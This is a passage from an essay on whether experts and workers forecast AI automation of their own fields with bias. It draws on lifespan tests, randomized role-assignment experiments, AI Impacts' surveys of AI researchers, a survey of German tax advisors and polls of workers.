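Sarma and colleagues say the field does not yet have settled forecasts against which to check forecasters' accuracy. Researchers can partly make up for this by asking people to predict something that can be checked immediately. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about when computers will have subjective experiences, and also asked them to forecast their peers' answers. Accurate forecasts of peers' answers show that an expert understands what colleagues think, but those colleagues may all be wrong about AI.

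### Whether people predict AI just before their own death

Researchers can sometimes test for a self-serving pattern without waiting for an outcome. Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and compared them with the years the predictors would turn 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the years matched for every predictor, though nobody kept the data. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later generalized this into a "law" that people expect exciting technologies to arrive at about the last moment when they could still benefit from them.

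Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die, and they compared that with the predicted date. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and they concluded that the law doesn't hold for human-level AI.

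The Maes-Garreau law is a good model for testing whether forecasters place AI's limits at their own level of ability. It makes a definite claim about where predicted dates should fall relative to the predictor's death, and anyone can check that claim against public records. The equivalent test for AI forecasts would measure the distance between the predicted limit and the forecaster's own skill.

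But if the dates were spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the predictor's death, about 18% would fall within five years of it by chance. The observed 22% therefore gives no sign of a strong effect, though a weak one could easily go unnoticed. Some people also made several predictions, so the 55 are not fully independent. And those who expect AI long after their own death may not bother to publish a date.

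The test also covers only a strict version of the law, in which people predict human-level AI at the end of their own lifetime. Someone who hopes to see it should be happy with any date within their lifetime. But counting all such predictions as evidence of wishful thinking would be too generous to the law, because it would include a 30-year-old with good reasons to expect AI in 20 years.

A better check is whether older people expect AI sooner, since they have less time left. AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between age and the predicted wait. Suppose predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, and factors unrelated to age give their predictions a standard deviation of 25 years. If everyone otherwise predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, the correlation would be about −0.4. With 55 predictions, the margin of error is about 0.27, so a result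 near zero would rule this out. It wouldn't rule out a weaker bias in which each extra year of age shortens the predicted wait by half a year, because that would produce a correlation of only about −0.2.

AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for technologies that would directly save people from dying. Mind uploading would do that, but human-level AI wouldn't by itself. So the results are evidence against one kind of wishful thinking about one technology, and they provide little evidence about whether translators expect to keep their jobs.

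Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive in about 20 years. That is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too late for the forecast to be proved wrong during their career. About 36% of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, which fits the suspicion, but people who honestly don't know might also choose 20 years because it sounds moderate.

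The same paper reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but it sorted the two groups incorrectly. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that the column Armstrong and Sotala apparently used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it, so some people, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Anyone comparing insiders with outsiders could make the same mistake. It didn't affect the lifespan test, which compared dates with ages and didn't depend on who counted as an expert.

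### Assigning people a side at random

Lawyers differ from outsiders in what they know, what they have to gain and why they chose law. Experiments can isolate the effect of having a stake by assigning it at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a motorcycle accident. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. The judge had awarded $30,560, and in the standard version of the experiment, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'.

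Neither inside knowledge nor choice of career can explain the gap, since both sides had the same information and the career explanation is also ruled out. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version that also varied when the students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. If people form biased beliefs by reading evidence selectively, those who learn their role first should disagree more and find it harder to settle. The original experiment found more failed negotiations in that group, and *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports largely similar results from repeating it. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

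Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, assigned 391 law students to argue for one side of a real insider-trading case or to act as a judge. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win at the Supreme Court, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it, and the students who acted as judges were in between. In most classes, students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

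As Spamann points out, two conflicting predictions can't both be right, so a systematic difference between randomly chosen groups shows bias even if we don't know how the court would have ruled. The difference doesn't show whether one group or both were biased. The argument also doesn't apply directly to lawyers and outsiders who disagree about AI, because they start with different information.

A similar experiment on AI could use people who work in neither law nor accounting. Researchers would tell half of them that they must speak for lawyers in a mock hearing on automation, and the other half that they must speak for accountants. Everyone would then read the same evidence about what AI can do in both fields and forecast its progress. If each group gave later dates for the profession it represented, this would show that taking a side is enough to produce an own-field gap.

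This wouldn't prove that people believed what they wanted to believe. Spamann notes that in earlier experiments the bias persisted after people had given up their role and no longer had a reason to favour it. They may have built a coherent story around the first arguments they looked for and found it convincing.

People who take on a lawyer's role for an afternoon also differ from career lawyers, who have far more at stake but know more about law. Studies of practising lawyers find that their predictions favour their own side, but Spamann notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so we can't isolate the effect of the role from those studies.

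### Paying for accuracy and listing counterarguments

To test the effect of incentives, researchers would pay a random half of the forecasters for accuracy and the rest a flat fee. If paying for accuracy reduces the own-field gap, some forecasters were giving late dates because they hadn't tried hard or wanted to make a point. In a review of experiments in law and economics, McAdams (1998) notes that people often behave differently when their decisions affect their pay.

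If paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't change their forecasts, they probably believe what they say, but the belief may still be motivated. Babcock and colleagues rewarded accurate guesses, and plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses still differed by more than $20,000. Everyone could earn a reward, so the study doesn't show how large the gap would have been without one. A $50 prize is also unlikely to offset what a radiologist might lose by telling colleagues that AI will replace radiologists. Researchers could therefore also vary whether forecasts are anonymous or named. If the gap grows when names are attached, people are adjusting what they say for an audience.

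Asking people to think about the other side's case worked much better for Babcock and colleagues. In half of the pairs, both students had to list weaknesses in their own case before they guessed. The average gap was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and the share that failed to settle was 4% rather than 35%. With only 23 pairs listing weaknesses, the remaining gap could be zero or well over $10,000. In the same researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune.

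Researchers could ask some lawyers to list reasons why AI might master law sooner than they expect, and others to list reasons why it might take longer. If the first group changes its forecasts a lot and the second hardly does, the lawyers had probably been neglecting evidence for an earlier date. But some may just say what they think the researchers want to hear. Even a sincere change may not make a forecast more accurate, so researchers would still need to check the forecasts against what happens.

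### Changing people's skill, or their opinion of it

A correlation between forecasters' skill and the limits they predict doesn't show that skill influenced the predictions, since more skilled forecasters also know more. To test this, researchers could change forecasters' beliefs about their own skill without changing what they know about AI.

A newly invented board game would work better than chess, because its players would have no ratings and little idea how good they are. They would see how a partly trained program performs and predict its level after another month of training. Researchers could then train the program for that month and pay people for accuracy. In one existing strategy game, a program by Straka and colleagues beat the best players after only a week of training.

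Before making their predictions, the players would try a long set of puzzles. The researchers would then randomly choose whether to rate each player only on puzzles they did well on or only on puzzles they did badly on. Suppose the two groups come to believe their ratings differ by 200 points, and the limits they predict differ by 160. Knowledge of the game couldn't explain this slope of 0.8, because the groups are equally good and have seen the same program. The researchers would have to explain the ratings to everyone afterwards.

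A disappointing score may also hurt people's pride, which could make them more dismissive of the program. Researchers could check for this by giving a third group a bad result on an unrelated vocabulary test. If that group's predictions fall too, wounded pride is a better explanation than people judging the program by their own rating. The researchers must also ask players how good they now think they are, because the experiment can't test for the bias if players ignore their ratings, as many people ignored their trivia scores.

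This experiment wouldn't work on established experts, because a grandmaster knows her rating and won't believe a different one. It would show whether people can mistake their own limits for a machine's, but not whether experts with reliable ratings do so.

Researchers could change novices' actual skill by training them. They could randomly assign one group to learn to translate contracts and another to learn to prepare tax returns, and ask both groups for forecasts about both fields before and after the course. Because the assignment is random, career choice couldn't explain why people trained in a field forecast it differently from people who weren't. If people's forecasts for the field they had studied also became more accurate, they had learned something useful about it. If they predicted later dates but were no more accurate, the course had probably either made them attached to the skill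 or taught them what is hard for people but not what is hard for AI.

A third group could learn the same facts about translation from lectures but never translate anything. If only those who had practised gave later dates, effort would be a more likely cause than knowledge. But a 40-hour course can't give students the judgement of someone with 20 years' experience, and students who learn to prepare tax returns don't have clients they could lose.

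### Judging work without knowing who made it

Practitioners may rate AI's work poorly because they see real flaws, or because they know that an AI produced it. Researchers can separate these by asking lawyers and outsiders to mark the same contracts, and telling only a random half of each group which ones an AI wrote. Suppose the AI's contracts get these average marks out of ten:

| | Authors hidden | Authors shown |
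|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 8 | 7.5 |
| Lawyers | 7 | 5 |

Lawyers rate the AI's contracts 2.5 points lower than outsiders do when they know who wrote them, and one point lower when they don't. So knowing who wrote them accounts for 1.5 points of the gap, and something in the contracts themselves accounts for the rest. To test whether lawyers are right about that remaining difference, researchers could plant errors in some contracts and see who notices them.

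Marking down work because it is labeled as AI-written isn't necessarily biased. A lawyer who knows that AI sometimes invents court cases has good reason to trust a citation less when an AI wrote it. Researchers could allow for this by letting all the graders check the citations before they give a mark.

Adding work by people of different ability would also test whether judges can recognise skill greater than their own.

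Practitioners may recognise AI's style even without a label, so the researchers should ask them to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each contract. The experiment also covers only today's work, so a lawyer could mark the AI's contracts fairly and still be far too pessimistic about what it will write in 2036.

### Combining the experiments

Researchers could use the new board game to test motive, projection (judging the program's limit by one's own) and knowledge together. They would ask half of the players to prepare to speak for the human side in a debate about people and machines, and give the other half no side. They would give half a high rating and half a low one, and teach half a thorough course in strategy and the rest only the rules. Making these three splits randomly and independently would produce eight groups. With 100 players in each group, every comparison would use all 800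 people and have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

If speaking for the human side lowered the predicted limits, taking sides would be a cause of the bias. If paying for accuracy reduced that effect, motive would probably be a cause too. If players who received higher ratings predicted higher limits, they would be projecting their own ability onto the AI. If the course made predictions more accurate, knowledge would also affect the forecasts. The month's training would then show which groups had predicted limits that were too low.

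But nobody has spent a career on a newly invented game, so researchers would also need to study working professionals. They could ask lawyers, translators and radiologists to predict how well AI will do a year later on tests of all three professions, graded by judges who don't know who did the work. Each forecaster would also predict how well the best humans will do, to show how well the forecaster knows what top performers can achieve. For each profession, a random half of the forecasters from the other two would first read the practitioners' reasons for expecting AI to struggle. If reading these reasons brought the outsiders' forecasts closer to the practitioners' and made them more accurate, much of the gap between the two groups came from inside knowledge. If it brought the forecasts closer but made them less accurate, the practitioners' reasons were persuasive but wrong.

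Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Spamann and Babcock and colleagues assigned people a side, while Dreyfuss and Raux paid people to predict how an AI would perform. None changed what people believed about their own skill. And their participants predicted court decisions or answers to maths problems, unlike the tax advisors in *Beliefs about Bots*, who judged their own occupation.

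## Whether experts expect their own field to be automated last

In 2025 Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a leading Silicon Valley venture capital firm, said that investing in start-ups may be one of the last jobs people still do when AI does everything else. He argued that even the best investors miss most of the great companies of their time, picking perhaps two out of ten. He concluded that the work is more art than science and depends on taste, psychology and relationships with founders.

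The low success rate doesn't support his conclusion. If luck largely decides which start-ups succeed, a program that also picked two successes out of ten would be just as good, and cheaper. If luck matters less, a better judge could pick more successes. His point about relationships is more convincing, because founders choose their investors and may prefer a human. But that preference would protect investors' jobs even if AI picked companies much better than they do.

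One remark, such as Nate Silver's forecast about his own trade, isn't enough to tell whether self-interest or inside knowledge shaped it. Surveys can be more informative because they ask the same question of many members of a profession, including those who would never volunteer an opinion.

### What AI researchers expect for four jobs

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do various jobs, including their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first. In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) answered. A job counted as automatable once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought this had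 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen by certain years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

That year was 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. For the job of AI researcher, the paper gives separate figures by where respondents took their first degree. The table converts the waiting times into calendar years.

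| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2029 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Retail salesperson | 2035 | 2036 | 2026 |
| Surgeon | 2062 | 2057 | 2047 |
| AI researcher | 2096 | 2140 | 2125 |
| All jobs | 2147 | 2185 | 2120 |

All three groups expected AI research to be automated last of the four jobs, between 34 and 83 years after surgery. But dates this distant are rough. In the Asian figures, machines master every job five years before they master AI research, which is impossible because AI research is one of the jobs. Some respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so a date a century away depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

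Grace's team repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 774 people answered the questions about jobs. The instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to think about what is feasible, not what people will adopt. A founder's preference for a human investor therefore wouldn't count.

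In the 2025 journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the three surveys. Compared with the 2016 respondents, those in the later surveys gave later dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers. If researchers had become more protective of their own job as AI improved, we would expect the opposite.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The remaining respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but to be able to do every occupation only by 2098.

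### Why the question about jobs gives such late dates

In all four surveys, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation more than 50 years after they could do every task. But occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. They suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may think about when employers will use the machines, despite the instructions. In 2016, researchers expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2061, decades before any of the three regional groups expected machines to take over AI research.

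Whatever the reason, we can't compare the date for AI researchers from one set of questions with the date for all tasks from the other. That comparison would make researchers seem to expect their own job to be automated only after machines were already better than them at every part of it.

The 2023 survey also asked about some tasks that AI researchers and mathematicians do for a living. The waiting times for a 50% chance were:

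| Task | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve long-standing problems in mathematics | 27 |

AI researchers expected machines to write good machine-learning papers two years after they can wire a house and three years before they can publish in top mathematics journals. So they didn't put their own work last when asked about tasks. Their job also includes other work, such as deciding what a laboratory should study, but it would be odd if that accounted for most of the extra decades they expected before the whole job is automated.

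The survey also asked people to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into the categories of O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. These five categories contain 312 answers and 774 people took part in the survey, so the number who answered this question is between 312 and 774. Between 12% and 29% of them therefore chose a computer or mathematical occupation, the category closest to their own work.

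That share is higher than we would expect if people picked at random from O*NET's more than 20 categories. But the category also includes mathematicians, statisticians and programmers, and the same set of questions asked about AI researchers by name, which may have put that job in people's minds. At least seven in ten respondents thought of some other job.

### Whether AI research should come last

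If AI can do AI research, it can automate the remaining jobs itself, so AI research need not be automated last. One argument for putting it last is that somebody has to automate the other jobs, so AI researchers will have work until nothing else is left. The research does have to continue until then, but people don't have to do it.

A better argument is that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly learn to do everything else. AI research would then be one of the last human jobs, because the others would be automated soon after it. People who believed this should give similar dates for the automation of AI research and of all jobs. In 2016, the European dates were 51 years apart and the North American ones 45. The median respondent also gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply.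 So this argument doesn't explain most respondents' answers, though it may be sound.

AI researchers may also know of difficulties in their field that outsiders miss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions two: researchers must work towards ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. But surgeons could probably list difficulties that AI researchers have never thought of, and AI researchers who don't know about them would forecast too early a date for automating surgery. AI research would then look late by comparison, even if the researchers hadn't exaggerated its difficulty.

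If pride in their own ability made researchers predict later dates, the most successful ones should have given later dates than the rest. Grace and colleagues tested something close to this in 2016. Respondents whose citation counts were one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) predicted a wait about 10% shorter until machines can do every task. The margin of error runs from 30% shorter to 17% longer, so there may be no link, but the most cited researchers are unlikely to have given much later dates. Where respondents had studied mattered far more. Those who had studied in North America predicted a wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia, though both groups had the same profession and presumably a similar interest in keeping it.

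To measure an own-field gap, we also need to know when outsiders expect AI research to be automated, but Grace's surveys asked only AI researchers. European respondents expected it in 2096, 34 years after surgery. If people who work in neither field also expect a 34-year difference, there is no own-field gap. If they expect a ten-year difference, the gap is 24 years.

The closest comparison comes from a pilot study on a different question, described in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It asked how likely it is that AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are further from the field, gave 8%. Portfolio cites the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in which the public also expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. People who expect slower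 progress in general would probably also give a later date for the automation of AI research. AI researchers' dates for their own job might therefore be earlier than outsiders' dates, though that wouldn't rule out an own-field gap.

### How the dated forecasts have turned out

If AI researchers give dates that are too late for everything, their late date for AI research doesn't show that they see their own work differently. The forecasts for the four jobs can't be used to test this yet, because the earliest date, for truck drivers, is 2027. But in 2016, Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 milestones, and respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. That period ended in 2026, so those forecasts can now be checked.

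The researchers' forecasts for nearer dates were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs by 2024 and good high-school history essays by 2026, and language models did both several years sooner. They expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a clothing-shop worker by 2022, but the researchers who answered in 2023 still placed this in the future. These mixed results fit Asterisk's judgement that the median forecasts were about right overall.

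The experts' worst known miss was a forecast about a field other than their own. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in about 2050. In 2025, roughly 25 years earlier than forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student had scored 90.

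One example proves little, particularly because a forecast of 2050 can so far be shown to be too late but not too early. But it suggests another explanation for why researchers gave AI research such a late date. They may have overestimated how long AI needs for difficult intellectual work in general, and AI research is the most intellectually difficult of the four jobs in the survey. If so, they would have put it last even if they had worked in another field.

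Later surveys don't show that respondents learned from the early successes. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 results, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023. Some of this may be an artefact of the survey, because the team asked when each task would become feasible whether or not it thought AI could already do it. Respondents could therefore give a future date for something that had already happened. The wording of the question also affects forecasts. In 2023, people asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a year 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away.

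Respondents also estimated how far AI had come towards human level in their own area of research, such as computer vision, since they started working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years to reach human level, compared with 24 years in the same survey for machines that can do every task. The 19-year figure is about what AI can do in the area, not who will do the research, but it isn't what we would expect from people who think their own speciality is uniquely hard.

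### Researchers and programmers who expect to go early

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that research staff at leading AI companies already delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

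These figures describe current work and don't show that the rest of the job will be automated soon. Writing code is the easiest part of the job to count. An agent may also achieve less in a day than a person does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

But Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Its staff would be unlikely to say this if they thought their work needed a rare human talent. However, the company sells AI, so it has an interest in predicting an early date, just as Andreessen has an interest in predicting a late one. If we dismiss one forecast because of the forecaster's interest, we should also discount the other.

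A small poll suggests that people outside the big laboratories share these expectations. The Lithuanian news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI when AI will be able to speed up its own development with little human help. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 26% said it already can, 21% said it will within two years, and only 3% said never. Speeding up AI development in this way falls short of fully replacing AI researchers, and the 103 volunteers may not be typical of the field, but almost half expected AI to take over a large part of their own work within two years, if it hadn't already.

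A survey's result can therefore depend heavily on who answers it. Grace and colleagues think their fourth survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. If those researchers expect AI research to be automated early, the survey's dates for it will be later than the profession as a whole expects. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early.

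### German tax advisors and the jobs around them

*Beliefs about Bots* reports a survey sent to everyone on Germany's official register of tax advisors between November 2024 and April 2025. Excluding people who had retired or gave implausible answers left 1,736 respondents, 98% of them tax advisors and three quarters self-employed. Each estimated what share of the core work of tax clerks, certified tax assistants, tax advisors and auditors could be automated as of 2024.

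The study compared these estimates with scores from the Job-Futuromat, a tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute's experts list an occupation's core tasks and decide which of them a computer could do entirely with current technology. The score is the share of core tasks a computer could do, so an occupation with five such tasks out of eight would score 62.5%.

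| Occupation | Benchmark | Respondents below the benchmark | Average rise after seeing all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Nearly all the tax advisors gave a lower figure for their own occupation than the experts did, but they did much the same for the other three occupations. Protectiveness toward their own profession therefore doesn't explain most of the underestimation.

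Leaving aside clerks, whose benchmark of 100% nobody could exceed, respondents underestimated their own job slightly more often than the others. The share who answered below the benchmark was about 4 percentage points higher for tax advisors than for assistants, and about 9 points higher than for auditors. Even these gaps may arise because people prefer round numbers. Someone who answers 60% for both tax advisors and auditors is below the tax advisor benchmark of 62% but above the auditor benchmark of 57%. An answer of 80% for assistants equals the benchmark, so it doesn't count as an underestimate.

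Next, the researchers randomly divided respondents into four groups. One saw only its own estimates, one also saw the benchmarks for clerks and assistants, one saw those for advisors and auditors, and one saw all four. Everyone then gave new estimates. Those who saw no benchmarks hardly changed their answers, while the others raised theirs. People who saw benchmarks only for clerks and assistants also raised their estimates for advisors and auditors, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the numbers.

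The study also measured a learning rate, which shows how strongly people adjust their estimates towards new information. Suppose two advisors estimate 20% and 50% for their own job, then learn that the benchmark is 62%. If each closes 30% of the gap, their learning rate is 0.3, and their estimates rise by 12.6 and 3.6 points, an average of 8.1. If both estimates instead rise by 8.1 points, the average is the same but the learning rate is zero, because the advisor who started further from the benchmark moved no more than the other.

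The learning rate was highest for clerks and assistants and statistically indistinguishable from zero for tax advisors, the respondents' own job. Respondents raised their estimate for tax advisors by about as much as for auditors, but those who had been furthest from the experts' figure didn't move detectably more than the rest. They may have been defending their profession, but they may also have trusted their own knowledge of it more than a government website. That would be reasonable, since people who know a subject well should change their minds less when they hear one more opinion.

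Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern for clerks well. After seeing the benchmarks, respondents revised their estimates for clerks more than for any other occupation, yet they had little reason to want clerks' work to be hard to automate. Most run their own firms, and learning how much AI could automate led them to expect higher profits. Even among those who saw no benchmarks, about 72% considered automation an opportunity.

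The benchmark might also be too high. It gives every core task the same weight and ignores any task not on its list. When the researchers asked why firms still hire clerks whose work is supposedly 100% automatable, respondents often said that clients want personal explanations and someone to trust. *Beliefs about Bots* cites a 2023 study by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers also underestimated how automatable their own occupations were. But that study used the Job-Futuromat too, so if the tool exaggerates, it makes both groups look biased.

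As with the AI researchers, only one profession answered, so we can't tell whether outsiders would have given tax advisors a higher figure.

### What workers expect for themselves and for everyone else

In a survey published in 2016, the Pew Research Center found that 65% of American adults expected robots and computers to be doing much of people's work within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own job or profession to still exist in its current form then. Commentators often present these numbers as a contradiction.

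People can be right that machines will do much of the work and also right that their own jobs will last. If machines completely took over 20 of every 100 jobs, someone could fairly call that much of the work, and the other 80 workers would be right to expect their jobs to last. Machines could also do a third of the tasks in every job without eliminating any of the jobs.

The 80% of workers who told Pew they expected their jobs to last could all be rational even if as few as 40% of jobs do. Benoît and Dubra showed that the number of rational people who think they probably belong to a group can be up to twice the number who do. To find a bias, Pew would have had to ask both workers and outsiders for probabilities.

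Americans have since become gloomier about jobs in general. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 71% told Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs. In an August 2026 Elon University poll of 1,158 American adults, 83% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. The Turkish newspaper Dünya's report on the poll, *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?*, adds that the figure was 80% among people who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the past week, so they were about as pessimistic as respondents overall.

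Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed American adults, in which only about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023. Twice as many had moved into a job that AI created, and 9% had received a promotion connected with AI. Given this experience, a worker could sensibly expect AI to eliminate many jobs eventually and still feel safe for the next few years.

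People are much more hopeful about their own workplaces than about their country. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and compared their answers with those of employees. The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their own firms by 0.7% on average over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment at theirs by 0.5%.

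This is harder to reconcile than Pew's two percentages. If AI adds jobs at the average firm, it can't easily reduce total employment unless it also drives many firms out of business or keeps new ones from starting. But the surveys cover different countries and periods, and people may expect the losses to come after the three years Yotzov and colleagues asked about.

Executives and employees also disagree about what will happen at the same kinds of firm over the same period, so at least one group's average must be wrong. Employees have more reason to hope that AI won't eliminate jobs. Executives decide whom to hire and know their own plans, but 90% of them reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, so most of them are also predicting something they haven't seen.

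## Forecasting and persuasion, where a predicted limit is being tested

Most forecasts about jobs will take years to check, but researchers are already testing the two limits Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. AI systems now compete directly with the best human forecasters and with unusually persuasive people.

### The best score a forecaster could get

If events are partly a matter of chance, even a perfect forecaster can't expect a Brier score of 0. When an event has a 90% chance, the best forecast is 90%. That forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. For an event with a 60% chance, the best expected score is 0.24. On a test where half of the questions are of each kind, nobody can expect to do better than the average of the two, 0.165.

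A forecaster who scores 0.19 on this test has 0.025 left to gain. In general, someone who forecasts q for an event whose true chance is p has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is irreducible error, and the second depends on the forecaster. If the second part averages 0.025, the forecasts are typically about 16 percentage points from the true chances.

Outside invented examples, we know the forecasts and the outcomes but not the true chances. An election happens once, and a win looks the same whether it had a 60% chance or a 90% chance. We can check whether the events that someone calls 75% likely happen about 75% of the time, but a forecaster can pass that check and still be far from the limit. Someone who can't tell the 60% questions from the 90% questions could say 75% every time. In the long run 75% of the events would happen, and the score would be 0.1875. Nobody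 could know from the results that 0.165 was possible until somebody learned to tell the questions apart.

The limit also depends on the available information. If a new kind of poll divided the 60% events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 30% chance, the best expected score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15 for those events and from 0.165 to 0.12 for the whole test. So a good score shows, luck aside, that the limit is at least that good, but not how much better it is.

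Luck matters in short contests. Over 50 questions, a perfect forecaster would still lose about one time in twelve to someone who always says 75%. A contest would need about 230 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

### Reeves and Alexander on the room above humans

Daniel Reeves thinks the best human forecasters are already near the limit. His main evidence is a study of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract works as a probability. The day before the 2008 US presidential election, for example, a contract that would pay a dollar if Barack Obama won cost 92 cents. Anyone who knows better than the market can make money by correcting it, so markets should be hard to beat.

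Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, measured how much better markets predict than very simple methods do, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Their football model starts with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning, then adds half the difference between the two teams' shares of recent wins. Their film model uses only the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film. They also tried cruder guesses that ignore which teams are playing or which film is opening. The table gives the typical size of the errors, with the film figures converted from logarithms.

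| Prediction | Market | Simple model | Cruder guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points difference in football | 13.3 points | 13.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Whether the home team wins at baseball | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A film's opening revenue | a factor of 1.9 | a factor of 2.0 | a factor of 6.7 |

The football market was also only 1% more accurate than the average guess in an online prediction contest. When Goel and colleagues adjusted the market's forecasts for which teams were playing, the forecasts got no better, so the market wasn't making an obvious mistake about particular teams.

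In AGI Friday, Reeves says that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly better at them than humans. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor picked an exceptional task as their test, and he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. He compares them to someone who says superintelligence won't matter because AI can't beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

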